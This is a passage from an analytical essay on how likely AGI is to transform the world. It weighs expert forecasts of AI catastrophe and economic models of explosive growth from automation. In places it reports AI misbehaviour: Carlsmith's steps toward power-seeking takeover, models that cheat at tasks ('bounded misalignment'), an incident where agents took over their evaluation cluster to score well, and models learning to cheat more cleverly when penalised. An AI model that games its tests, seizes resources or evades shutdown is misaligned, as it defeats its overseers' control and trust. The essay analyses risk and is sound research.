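| | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

None of these forecasts assumes that anyone builds AGI. The specialists' probability that a tenth of humanity will die by 2100 is about six times the superforecasters', and their probability of extinction is about eight times as high. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the two groups barely converged after months of debate, although participants had incentives to persuade one another. They disagreed more about AI than about any other risk.

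It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant questions they rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the AI specialists, the top fifth, only five people, gave a median 3 percent chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2100. Superforecasters beat specialists at this task mainly by predicting the answers of other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group.

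By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on them. The long-term forecasts may never get a proper test. As *The Extinction Tournament* points out, humanity's survival to 2100 would hardly show whether 3 percent or 0.4 percent was the better estimate. The forecasts are also old for this field, since participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

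To use such figures in the chain, one has to make them conditional on AGI. If AI can cause the catastrophe only by way of AGI, the conversion is simple:

P(catastrophe | AGI) = P(catastrophe) / P(AGI)

Someone who sees a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and an 80 percent chance of AGI by then, should put the chance of catastrophe at 6.25 percent if AGI arrives (5/0.8). With only a 25 percent chance of AGI, that figure rises to 20 percent. If narrower AI systems cause some of the risk, the part that occurs in worlds without AGI has to be subtracted first. If that part is 1 of the 5 percentage points, the figure in the 80 percent case is 5 percent (4/0.8).

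After the tournament, the organisers asked participants what they would expect if AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI specialists' rose from 2 to 6 percent. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3 and 7 percent. The conditional and original forecasts aren't fully comparable, because the conditional question covered extinction from any cause. It also used a demanding definition of AGI, requiring cheap systems that fully replace human labour or a transformation just as profound.

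Nobody asked the conditional question about the death of a tenth of humanity. If those forecasts rose by the same factors, they would be about 9.5 percent for superforecasters and 36 percent for specialists. Both figures are probably too high, because weaker AI could cause the smaller disaster, so less of its risk depends on AGI.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, took a different approach and divided the path to an AI takeover into steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and the deadline is 2070. Hadshar lists the first four:

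- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation: 65 percent.
- There are strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80 percent.
- Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy: 40 percent.
- Some deployed systems do seek power in ways that have a large impact, such as more than $1 trillion of damage: 65 percent.

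These multiply to 13.5 percent. Carlsmith's total for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential was 5 percent, which implies a chance of about 37 percent that serious damage would lead to it. In 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 percent. Assuming AGI roughly means taking the first step as given, which raises the original total to about 8 percent. The revised total rises to more than 15 percent if the first step still has a probability of 65 percent. The 13.5 percent isn't comparable with the tournament's catastrophe figures, because its threshold for serious damage, $1 trillion, is less than 1 percent of annual world output.

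People who work on AI safety now give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk who were due to attend the same summit estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. The question didn't assume AGI, but that matters little because the median respondent saw a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2033. Selection bias matters much more, because people who think the risk is small seldom spend their careers on it, and the results include only those who agreed to share their answers. The survey is therefore good evidence of what this community believes but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

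The most prominent recent warning came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026), he put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over one year and 15 percent over three. In a lecture in Toronto on 9 November, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (text in Christiano and Wiblin 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He gave no number in the lecture for the risk under realistic policies, but thought it would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

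None of these figures is conditional on AGI, and they cover a much shorter period than the others. Christiano's 85 percent chance of no disaster includes cases where sufficiently capable AI doesn't arrive in time. If we assume, purely for illustration, that such AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within three years, his 15 percent chance of disaster becomes 30 percent given its arrival. He is more pessimistic about the fastest route. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as thinking it "quite likely" that people lose control at some point if a rapid intelligence explosion leads to superintelligence. Christiano also said in the lecture that no such number is based on a quantitative model or reference class, which is a fair caveat because Freitas-Groff's reference classes disagree widely.

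Growiec and Prettner list individual estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI that range from zero, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to almost 100 percent, for Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares told Mounk, in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, that if anyone builds superintelligence, the most likely outcome is that everybody dies. These opinions concern machines that are better than the best human at every mental task, and so far more capable than the weak AGI in the forum post.

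### How good is the case for a low number?

Sceptics in the tournament stressed how difficult it would be to kill people on such a scale. About two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes that don't depend on the outside world. An AI system seeking resources or trying to avoid being switched off would gain almost nothing by hunting them down. One team compared them to raccoons, which an AGI would also have no reason to exterminate. Several nuclear powers would also be fighting back.

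This is a strong argument against extinction, and it helps explain why forecasters think the death of nearly everyone is so much less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity. It gives little reason to doubt disempowerment, because people would lose control of the future if AI systems ran the world's governments, factories and armies, even if those systems left the Sahara alone.

Physical obstacles also make misuse harder. *It's 2030* notes that somebody planning a biological attack has to obtain materials, manufacture the weapon and spread it without being caught, and that such attacks are very rare. Defenders can prepare with early detection of viruses, faster vaccines, better protective equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. In cybersecurity, *It's 2030* predicts that AI will help defenders more than attackers, since even a small hospital could afford AI agents that install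 patches and watch the network around the clock. It is less certain about biology. Openly available models keep improving, so a model's refusal to help an attacker mostly just delays the attacker, and the outcome depends on whether governments use that time.

Base rates also favour the sceptics, since people have predicted doom from many things and humanity has survived all of them. But most known extinction threats are natural events such as asteroid impacts, which can't look for a way around a defence as an AI system might. Participants on the other side of the tournament added that AI systems might invent weapons nobody has thought of, and that an attack might need to succeed only once.

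One recent argument for a lower probability of catastrophe is that current AI systems misbehave only in limited ways. *It's 2030* calls this "bounded misalignment". The models cheat at a task or break common-sense rules to finish it, but they mostly don't pretend to do one task while working towards an unrelated goal. If that holds, developers can use AI to monitor AI, because two systems with different tasks have no shared goal to conspire towards.

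The agents that took over their evaluation cluster fit this description, since they were trying to get a good mark on the test they were taking. Christiano draws nearly the opposite lesson. He thinks the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, and mainly lacked the ambition to take over completely and a view of humans as obstacles. He also argues that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

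The two agree on much of what happens now. The main question is whether misalignment stays bounded as systems become more capable and people trust them with more. *It's 2030* predicts that misalignment will either grow or shrink, because staying exactly level would be an unlikely coincidence. The paper is optimistic that developers can make it shrink with enough effort, but concedes that this remains to be seen and that even bounded misalignment could do extreme harm where the stakes are high. This is a reason to reject near-certainty of disaster, but not to put the risk as low as 0.1%.

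### Where does the chain's 10 percent fall?

The table replaces the post's 10 percent in the chain with several of these estimates. It keeps the growth estimate at 30 percent and the estimate for other changes at 10 percent.

| Source of the catastrophe estimate | Chance given AGI | P(TAI given AGI) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 37.6% |
| AI specialists in the tournament, extinction by 2100 | 6% | 40.8% |
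| The forum post | 10% | 43.3% |
| Carlsmith's revised estimate, converted | 15% or more | 46.5% or more |
| Median of the AI safety leaders, treating AGI as certain | 25% | 52.8% |
| Christiano's coin flip, for the fastest development | 50% | 68.5% |

Using the safety leaders' estimate of the chance of catastrophe instead of the superforecasters' raises P(TAI | AGI) by about 15 percentage points, while doubling the growth estimate raises it by 24. If the chance of catastrophe were zero, P(TAI | AGI) would still be 37 percent because of the other two routes.

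The risk also depends on how AGI is defined. Nearly everyone in the table had in mind systems that can replace human labour altogether or outwit the people in charge of them. A machine that does 30 percent of cognitive tasks is much less able to seize power, although it could still help someone make a pathogen, so the post's 10 percent is on the high side for the weak AGI it assumed. For HLMI, a reasonable range runs from about 1 percent, if one trusts the superforecasters and counts only extinction, to about 25 percent, if one trusts the safety leaders and also counts permanent disempowerment. Disempowerment is enough for a transformation, so the superforecasters' 1 percent leaves out part of what the chain should count, and the true figure for HLMI is more likely to be above 10 percent than close to 1 percent.

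## Why might AGI raise growth to 20 or 30 percent a year?

Extraordinary growth, the largest of the three routes in the forum post's estimate, means the world economy grows by more than 20 percent a year for a couple of decades. No large economy has come close to that rate. China averaged 9.5 percent a year between 1979 and 2018, while it was catching up with richer countries.

Economists who take such rates seriously point to two mechanisms. AGI could turn labour into something that factories can make, and it could do the research that improves technology. Either could happen without the other, but together they would raise growth much more than either would alone.

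### What happens if factories can make workers?

A simple model of an economy is:

Y = A × K^0.35 × L^0.65

Y is output, K is capital (such as machines and buildings) and L is labour. A is the level of technology, which determines how much output a given amount of capital and labour yields. The exponents are roughly the shares of income that go to owners of capital and to workers.

If the number of workers is fixed, doubling capital multiplies output by 2^0.35, or about 1.27, because the same people have to run twice as many machines. Sixteen times as much capital yields only 2.6 times the output, while the cost of replacing worn-out machines rises sixteenfold. Eventually replacement takes up all the investment and growth stops unless technology improves, so no rich country can achieve rapid growth just by saving more.

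If machines can do everything workers do, investment can increase L as well as K. Doubling both doubles output, so the returns to investment no longer diminish. Let *s* be the share of output that people invest, and *d* the share of capital that wears out each year. If K now includes the machine workers, then:

growth rate = *s* × (Y / K) − *d*

If an economy saves 40 percent of its output, each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year, and 5 percent of capital wears out annually, growth is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 11 percent a year. If each dollar of capital produces 70 cents instead, growth is 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.05, or 23 percent. Both calculations hold technology constant. If technology improved by 3 percent a year, growth would rise from 11 to 23 percent in about 19 years.

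These inputs are optimistic. In 2019 the United States had about $70 trillion of capital and produced about $20 trillion of output, or 29 cents per dollar of capital. At that ratio, with a saving rate of 20 percent, the formula gives growth of less than 1 percent. A boom therefore requires machine workers that cost little relative to what they produce.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate how cheap the machines must be. Their paper, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, is a review of the arguments from the research institute Epoch AI. Their model is much like the one above, with a slightly larger exponent on labour. The table applies their formula to several prices for a machine that does the work of one average American worker. The growth rates leave out wear and tear.

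| Price of one machine worker | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth if people save 20% | Growth if people save 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $1.51 | 30% | 61% |
| $45,000 | $0.70 | 14% | 28% |
| $100,000 | $0.40 | 8% | 16% |
| $150,000 | $0.30 | 6% | 12% |

The $15,000 is their own estimate, for AI software that uses computing power as efficiently as the brain. It relies on a guess that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. If the true number is ten times higher, the price is $150,000 and the table no longer shows a boom. But the price of computing power was halving about every 2.5 years when they wrote, and at that pace a tenfold fall takes a little over eight years. Better software could lower the price too, since nothing suggests the brain is as efficient as a thinking machine can be.

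The estimate leaves out two things that would lower growth. The first is that computer chips wear out or become obsolete much faster than buildings. If 30 percent of the capital needs replacing every year, an economy would have to save 40 percent of its income to grow by 30 percent a year, even with the $15,000 worker. Some East Asian countries have saved that much. The second is that physical work requires a robot body as well as a computer. Industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000 each, and a worker at that price belongs near the bottom of the table. Mass production would probably make robots cheaper, but nobody knows by how much.

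Adding machine workers could also raise income per person, because people would own what the machines produce. If the human population doubled instead, output might double too, but income per person would stay the same. Erdil and Besiroglu add that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output enormously without any new inventions. They concede that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than growth from adding people, especially if AI does little to speed up research.

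The result doesn't depend on one model. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, survey the economic literature and find that automating production raises growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. Machines needn't be perfect replacements for people. They have to be close enough substitutes that adding more machines can keep raising output even if the number of workers stays the same, which isn't true today. (If some essential tasks resist automation, the condition may fail.)

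The forum post's 30 percent estimate for growth is based partly on conversations with Trammell. The survey doesn't contradict that estimate, since it assigns no probabilities and its strongest result assumes that machines can do essentially all productive work. But it gives little support to a low estimate for HLMI, because HLMI meets that assumption by definition.

### Could machinery copy itself that fast?

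An economy that grows by 20 percent a year doubles in 3.8 years, and one that grows by 30 percent doubles in 2.6. For machines to drive this growth, mines, power plants, chip factories and robots would together have to build a second set of themselves in that time, while also producing whatever people consume.

Energy supply probably wouldn't prevent growth of 20 or 30 percent a year. In roughly a year, a modern solar panel generates as much energy as was used to make it, and it keeps working for decades. If a third of the electricity from such panels went into making more of them, the stock could grow by about a third a year. However, this calculation leaves out the work of producing the glass, silicon, factories and power lines that the panels also need.

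Robots could do the physical work of building. A group of factories whose robots did every job, including making more robots and building new factories, could use its own output to expand. If the group made goods each year worth half as much as its equipment, and used half of those goods to expand, it would grow by 25 percent a year before subtracting wear and tear. A single car plant can ship cars worth more than its equipment every year, but it buys most of its parts from other firms. Estimates of growth should therefore use the ratio of output to equipment for the whole supply chain, including the facilities that take longest to build, such as chip factories and mines.

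Some living things multiply much faster than 30 percent a year. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) points out that bacteria can double every 10 minutes in ideal conditions, and that phytoplankton, which are tiny ocean plants, can double every day using sunlight and dissolved minerals. This shows that no law of physics forbids a complicated system from growing by 30 percent a year. It's weak evidence about industry, though, because cells don't need chip factories to reproduce, and real populations stop growing when nutrients run out.

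The Earth has enough energy and land for a few decades of such growth. Sunlight brings more than 5,000 times as much energy to the surface as people use, according to Trammell and Korinek. Land is more limited, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that built-up areas cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land, so even if output needed land in strict proportion, it could grow somewhat less than a hundredfold. A hundredfold increase takes about 25 years at 20 percent growth and about 18 years at 30 percent.

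Long before the land ran out, its price would rise and slow growth. Trammell and Korinek model this by treating land and other natural resources as an input that nobody can manufacture. Long-run growth then equals the growth rate of technology divided by the share of income that goes to such inputs. Today they include labour and receive about 67 percent of income. If machines replaced labour, only natural resources would remain, with a share of about 5 percent. With technology improving by 1 percent a year, annual growth would rise from 1.5 percent to 20 percent.

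The stock of machines might also grow much faster than consumption. Suppose robots can build robots, but people still have to provide much of what consumers want, such as care and teaching. In one version of this case, with capital's share at 35 percent, a stock of machines growing by 30 percent a year raises consumption by only 10.5 percent a year. World output would miss Cotra's threshold even though the physical economy was changing very quickly.

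### What happens if machines do the research?

Economists often describe technological progress with an equation like this one:

growth rate of A = *k* × R^λ / A^β

A is again the level of technology, and *k* is a constant. The other terms are:

- R, research effort, which we can think of as the number of researchers, human or machine.
- λ (lambda), which measures how much extra researchers help. It is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results.
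- β (beta), which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it's above zero, the same number of researchers produces slower growth as technology advances.

For technology to grow at a steady rate, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so the growth rate of technology equals λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that λ/β is about one third for the American economy. Keeping technology growing by 1 percent a year therefore takes 3 percent more research effort each year. Each time technology doubles, it takes eight times as many researchers to keep the same pace.

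That explains why growth hasn't sped up even though the world has far more scientists than it had a century ago. It also suggests that economic growth will slow as population growth does, because the number of human researchers ultimately depends on the size of the population.

Machine researchers remove this limit, because a richer economy can build more of them. Whether growth then accelerates depends on what else machines can do.

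Suppose they do all the research, but production still needs people. With a fixed population, output rises in proportion to A, and so does the amount of capital available for research. Replacing R with A in the equation gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

(The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".) Growth speeds up only if λ is larger than β. If λ/β is one third, growth slows down, because ideas get harder to find faster than the economy can add machine researchers. At that ratio, with a growing population, automating research raises technology's long-run growth rate from one third of the population growth rate to one half. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, technology's growth rate rises from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

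Now suppose machines do the production as well. Output is A × K^α, where α (alpha) measures the returns to everything factories can make. It equals 1 if doubling all of it doubles output, and is lower if land or human labour holds output back. Capital grows in line with output, so K ∝ A × K^α, which we can rearrange to K ∝ A^(1/(1 − α)). If research effort grows with capital, then:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ/(1 − α) − β)

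If λ/β + α is greater than 1, the exponent is positive and growth accelerates. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same threshold and take λ/β to be 0.32, so α has to exceed 0.68. In today's economy α is about 0.35, so the sum is about 0.67 and growth doesn't accelerate. If machines replace labour while natural resources keep a 5 percent share, α is 0.95 and the sum is 1.27.

In these models, growth can accelerate so much that output becomes infinite in a finite time, which economists call a singularity. For example, if each doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into five times the length of the first. No real economy would reach a singularity, so it marks the point where the model stops applying, but growth could be extremely fast well before then.

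The one-third estimate is an average for the whole economy, and the estimates are much higher for the fields that matter most for AI. Trammell and Korinek calculate a λ/β of about 5 for semiconductors, because chips have improved about five times as fast as the research workforce has grown, and they report a figure above 1 for AI software. Software alone might therefore accelerate growth, because better software lets the same chips run more virtual researchers, who improve the software further. They estimate that the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. The world has about that many human researchers now, and the chips' total capacity has been doubling every ten months.

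Research in one sector can also make research in others more productive. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, which describes two feedback loops. One is technological, as when better chips speed up software research. The other is economic, since higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of the two loops is greater than the drag from ideas getting harder to find, even if no sector meets that condition by itself.

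In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that machines do all software research and that automation in other sectors is only 5 percent, far less than AGI could achieve. The model reaches a singularity, the point where its equations break down, within six years. This result depends on the recent pace of AI progress being a good guide to what full automation would achieve, and it is not a forecast of when measured growth will reach 30 percent.

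Trammell and Korinek describe several ways the loop could fail:

- Some experiments have to follow one another. A million virtual biologists still have to wait for the cells to grow, so there may be a maximum rate of progress that extra researchers can't raise.
- Progress may need information that comes only from using things in the real world. That information would grow with the economy, not with the number of chips.
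- Companies do research to earn profits before a rival overtakes them. If progress becomes so fast that an invention is obsolete within weeks, they may stop paying for it.

These objections are stronger against explosive growth from automated research alone than against explosive growth from AGI in general. Even if technology improved at a constant rate, the growth rate of output would rise over time if machines could do all production. Automated research may matter most because it would speed up the development of robots that can do this work.

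### Has growth accelerated like this before?

Davidson bases a separate argument on the fact that growth has sped up over the past several thousand years. The estimates Davidson cites have growth in GWP first passing 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took about 6,400 years and the second about 500, and a third would bring growth to 30 percent a year.

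Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a model to these figures and used it to estimate when growth would first exceed 30 percent a year. The median estimate was 2043, with an 80 percent range from 2034 to 2065. That date is unreliable, because the model predicts much faster growth since 1960 than the world has had.

Davidson attributes the acceleration to a feedback loop that later broke. For most of history, new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, families in rich countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Higher output no longer led to more people, and growth in output per person settled at about 2 percent a year. AI workers would restore the loop, since higher output would again produce more workers and more ideas.

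Some independent evidence supports this story. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions cut off from one another since about 10,000 BCE. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by initial population, as we would expect if more people have more ideas. But five regions is a tiny sample, and they differed in other ways, including which plants and animals people could domesticate.

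The main rival account is that growth jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution, for reasons that had little to do with population. The ancient figures are too uncertain to show which account is right, and growth rose faster at that time than even Roodman's model predicts. Davidson thinks the feedback loop probably mattered but doesn't fully explain the rise. A single jump would weaken the argument but not refute it, because anyone who accepts one unexplained jump needs a reason to rule out another.

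In 1400, economic growth of 3 percent a year could have seemed absurd because it was so far outside anything the world had seen, so the lack of precedent for 30 percent is not a good reason to dismiss it.

Davidson estimates a probability of more than one third that AI able to replace human workers would lead to growth above 30 percent a year. He sees a chance of more than 30 percent that such AI arrives in time, so he puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 percent. He considers the larger objections to be tasks that resist automation, limits on how fast a human economy can change, and the lack of any sign of a boom in economic data. The last objection mainly counts against explosive growth before about 2041. Trammell and Korinek still saw no sign of a boom when they revised their survey in September 2025.

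### How likely is it that something blocks the boom?

Erdil and Besiroglu weigh twelve arguments, three for explosive growth and nine against. The three in favour are that automated research and production reinforce each other, that the stock of machine workers could grow very fast, and that automating many tasks within a few years would cause a large one-time jump in output. For example, a tenfold jump over about nine years would mean growth of 30 percent a year. They consider the third argument the weakest, because the jump could easily happen too slowly for growth that fast.

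For each objection, they judge how likely it is to prevent explosive growth. They use verbal labels with fixed ranges, which the table gives as numbers:

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict the training or use of AI | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or slow-to-build capital runs short | 10–33% |
| AI takes over tasks too gradually | 10–33% |
| AI is too unreliable or misaligned to deploy widely | 10–33% |
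| Official statistics fail to record the growth | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| People insist on goods and services from other people | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed growth up | 1–10% |
| The laws of physics limit output | 1–10% |

None of these looks decisive, but there are nine of them. If they were independent, and each had the probability in the middle of its range, the chance that none blocks explosive growth would be about 24 percent. That chance would be 57 percent if every probability were at the bottom of its range, and 9 percent if every one were at the top.

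Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections aren't independent. If large numbers of very capable machines are good at solving problems in general, they'll find ways around several bottlenecks at once. If the machines are less useful than assumed in the models, investment will be weaker, automation will be slower, and governments will be under less pressure to allow it. Because the objections tend to hold or fail together, it's more likely that none of them holds than it would be if they were independent.

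Taking this into account, they judge explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" if AGI arrives this century, which on their scale means 33 to 66 percent. They consider anything below 20 percent unreasonably low. They also give roughly even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100, without assuming AGI. The two judgments are consistent only if they think AGI is very likely this century or if the two estimates fall in different parts of the 33 to 66 percent range. The first judgment is the relevant one for P(TAI | AGI) because it is conditional on AGI.

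Their target is growth of 30 percent a year for at least one year, while the forum post's is 20 percent a year for a couple of decades. A brief surge would meet their definition without being comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

Some of their "blocked" cases, however, would be transformations. They note that a 10,000-fold rise in output over 80 years wouldn't count as explosive. That is growth of about 12 percent a year, which is also below the forum post's threshold, but the total rise would far exceed all growth since 1800. A boom that statisticians failed to measure would still transform people's lives. Leaving out the objection about statistics raises the 24 percent to about 30, even if we treat the other objections as independent.

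These estimates depend heavily on judgment, as the objection about scarce inputs shows. Growth has become about 30 times faster since the agricultural era, and one major bottleneck, slower population growth, has appeared in that time. Applying a simple statistical rule to that record, Erdil and Besiroglu get a 40 percent chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold again. They then lower the figure because land and energy are still plentiful, and because machine workers could produce a temporary boom even if the objection is right. Lowering it seems reasonable, but the argument rests on one past bottleneck, and leaving the figure at 40 percent wouldn't be an obvious mistake.

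### What do measurements of AI doing AI research show?

The case for a research feedback loop is now partly empirical, because AI companies have begun to publish evidence of how AI speeds up their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the company's aim of building an automated AI researcher.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave evidence on particular skills. AI systems' scores on a test of reproducing published research from its code and data rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near-perfect fifteen months later. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks that take at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tests could measure.

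Choosing what to do next is a better test of research ability than finishing a set task. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult decision points from real research sessions. Its choices matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

The effect on output is harder to measure. The State of AI reports that 130 of Anthropic's research staff gave a median estimate of four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without AI. That was about half the company's headline figure for the increase in code, and it was self-reported rather than measured. The same account notes that Claude still fell well short at choosing goals. According to The Decoder, human code review had already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

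Together these figures show that AI is rapidly getting better at one kind of research, but not how much this speeds up AI progress. Jones (2025) argues that the speedup depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. Most of the published numbers measure skill at particular tasks, and one is a rough estimate of productivity.

These results are even weaker evidence about growth in the whole economy. Suppose AI permanently quadrupled research effort in every field, far more than anyone has measured. With λ/β at one third, technology would eventually be about 59 percent more advanced than it would otherwise have been (4^(1/3) is 1.59). That gain equals about 23 years of growth at 2 percent, and it would arrive gradually. A boom would require research effort to keep multiplying, or the gains to lead to machines that can do most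 other work.

Economists disagree about this partly because some of them leave out AI's role in research. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) traces the gap between two leading views to whether AI helps produce new knowledge. The evidence from Anthropic strongly suggests that it already does, at least in AI research. Forecasts that count only the tasks AI performs in ordinary production therefore omit this contribution, though nobody yet knows how large its effect will be.

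### Which parts of the argument does AGI supply?

The growth models assume more than the existence of AGI, and how much more depends on how AGI is defined. The table shows which of the necessary conditions AGI would meet by itself under each definition.

| Condition | Weak AGI | Middle AGI | HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do most cognitive work | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Machines can do research without people | Unclear | Except physical experiments | Yes |
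| Machines can do physical work | No | No | Yes |
| Machine workers are much cheaper than people | No | No | Cheaper, but perhaps not by much |
| People invest heavily in making more of them | No | No | No |
| Governments and the public allow it | No | No | No |

Price is the condition people most often overlook. AGI at "comparable cost" could mean a machine that costs $60,000 a year and replaces a worker who earns the same. If the machine lasts three years, its price is about $180,000, beyond the last row of the earlier price table. At a saving rate of 20 percent, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives growth of about 5 percent a year before wear and tear. A third of the machines would need replacing every year, so machines at that price couldn't sustain a boom. Employers would use them where they had some advantage, but explosive growth would have to wait until the price fell several-fold.

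Robots matter almost as much, because middle AGI could design them, run the factories' software and plan their supply chains, but people would still have to do the physical work until enough robots existed. This period might be short. Trammell and Korinek argue that faster research would lead sooner to machines that can do everything, so a boom that begins in software could spread to the physical economy. But the period might also last decades, and a forecaster who expects that should give middle AGI a considerably lower chance than HLMI of causing extraordinary growth.

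Getting people to invest enough looks easier than expanding the economy's physical capital fast enough. Machines that earn high returns give people a strong reason to buy more of them. Higher returns can also lead people to save less, since they can expect to be rich anyway, but Trammell and Korinek show that under common assumptions saving can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating. The nearest precedent for expanding physical capital that quickly is China's best years, when growth was around 15 percent, half the 30 percent considered here.

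Growth may also depend on whether AI development is allowed to move that fast, which isn't an economic matter, and some of the people building these systems would like to go more slowly. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

Davidson puts the probability of such growth at more than a third, and Erdil and Besiroglu put it at 33 to 66 percent. Both estimates allow for obstacles like these, but they concern AI that can replace people in nearly every job. They are a good reason to put the probability for HLMI above the forum post's 30 percent, perhaps near 50, but not to raise it for weak AGI, which lacks the robots and low prices that produce the boom in the models.

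## Would tasks that stay hard to automate hold growth down?

Models that predict an economic boom from AGI assume that machines can do nearly all work. If machines can do most work but people still have to do a few essential tasks, growth depends on how much the economy relies on those tasks. Most estimates suggest it relies on them heavily.

A weak link is an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output, however cheap the other tasks become. The usual illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle, and would have exploded even if every other part had been perfect.

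The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one task can replace another. If a task's price falls by 10 percent relative to the others, people use about 10 × σ percent more of it relative to the others. If σ is 0.5, they use only about 5 percent more and so spend less on it, whereas they spend more if σ is above 1. When σ is below 1, the economy needs every task, and total output stays finite even if the supply of one task is infinite.

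### How much does output rise if some tasks become free?

Divide all tasks into two groups, and let X₁ and X₂ be the amounts of each that the economy performs. Output Y is then:

1/Y^p = a/X₁^p + b/X₂^p, where p = (1 − σ)/σ

The constants a and b are weights. When σ is 1/2, p equals 1, and the equation works like the formula for the travel time of a two-stage journey. If a trip takes an hour by car and then an hour by ferry, an infinitely fast car would only halve the total time.

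In a competitive economy, the first group's share of income, *s*, equals its term's share of the right-hand side. If those tasks become infinitely cheap, X₁ grows without limit and its term vanishes. The right-hand side shrinks to (1 − *s*) times its old value, so output rises by this factor:

(1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 1/2, this equals 1/(1 − *s*). Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put software at about 2 percent of the American economy, so infinitely good software would make the country about 2 percent richer. The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level.

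| Share of income that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Only at 100 percent does the limit disappear.

The formula understates the gain in output over longer periods because it keeps the supply of the other tasks fixed, though people whose work is automated can move to other work. If all the resources once used in the automated tasks moved to the remaining ones and were just as productive there, the supply of those tasks would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), and the exponent in the formula would become −1/(1 − σ). With σ at 1/2, automating half the economy would then quadruple output instead of doubling it. The actual gain would probably fall between the two, since an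 accountant, for example, would need time to retrain as an electrician.

The size of the gain depends heavily on how AGI is defined. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns about a third of national income, so a weak AGI that does 30 percent of cognitive tasks would take over work that earns about 10 percent. With σ at 1/2, output would rise by 11 percent, or by 23 percent if all the displaced workers moved to other tasks. Middle AGI, which does nearly all cognitive work, would raise output by 50 percent, or by 125 percent if they all moved. Spread over ten years, a 125 percent rise would add about 8 percentage points to annual growth, and then the boost would end. That would be a remarkable decade, but a far smaller change than the Industrial Revolution.

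HLMI leaves no task that only people can do, so human labour can't be the weak link. Something else would have to limit output.

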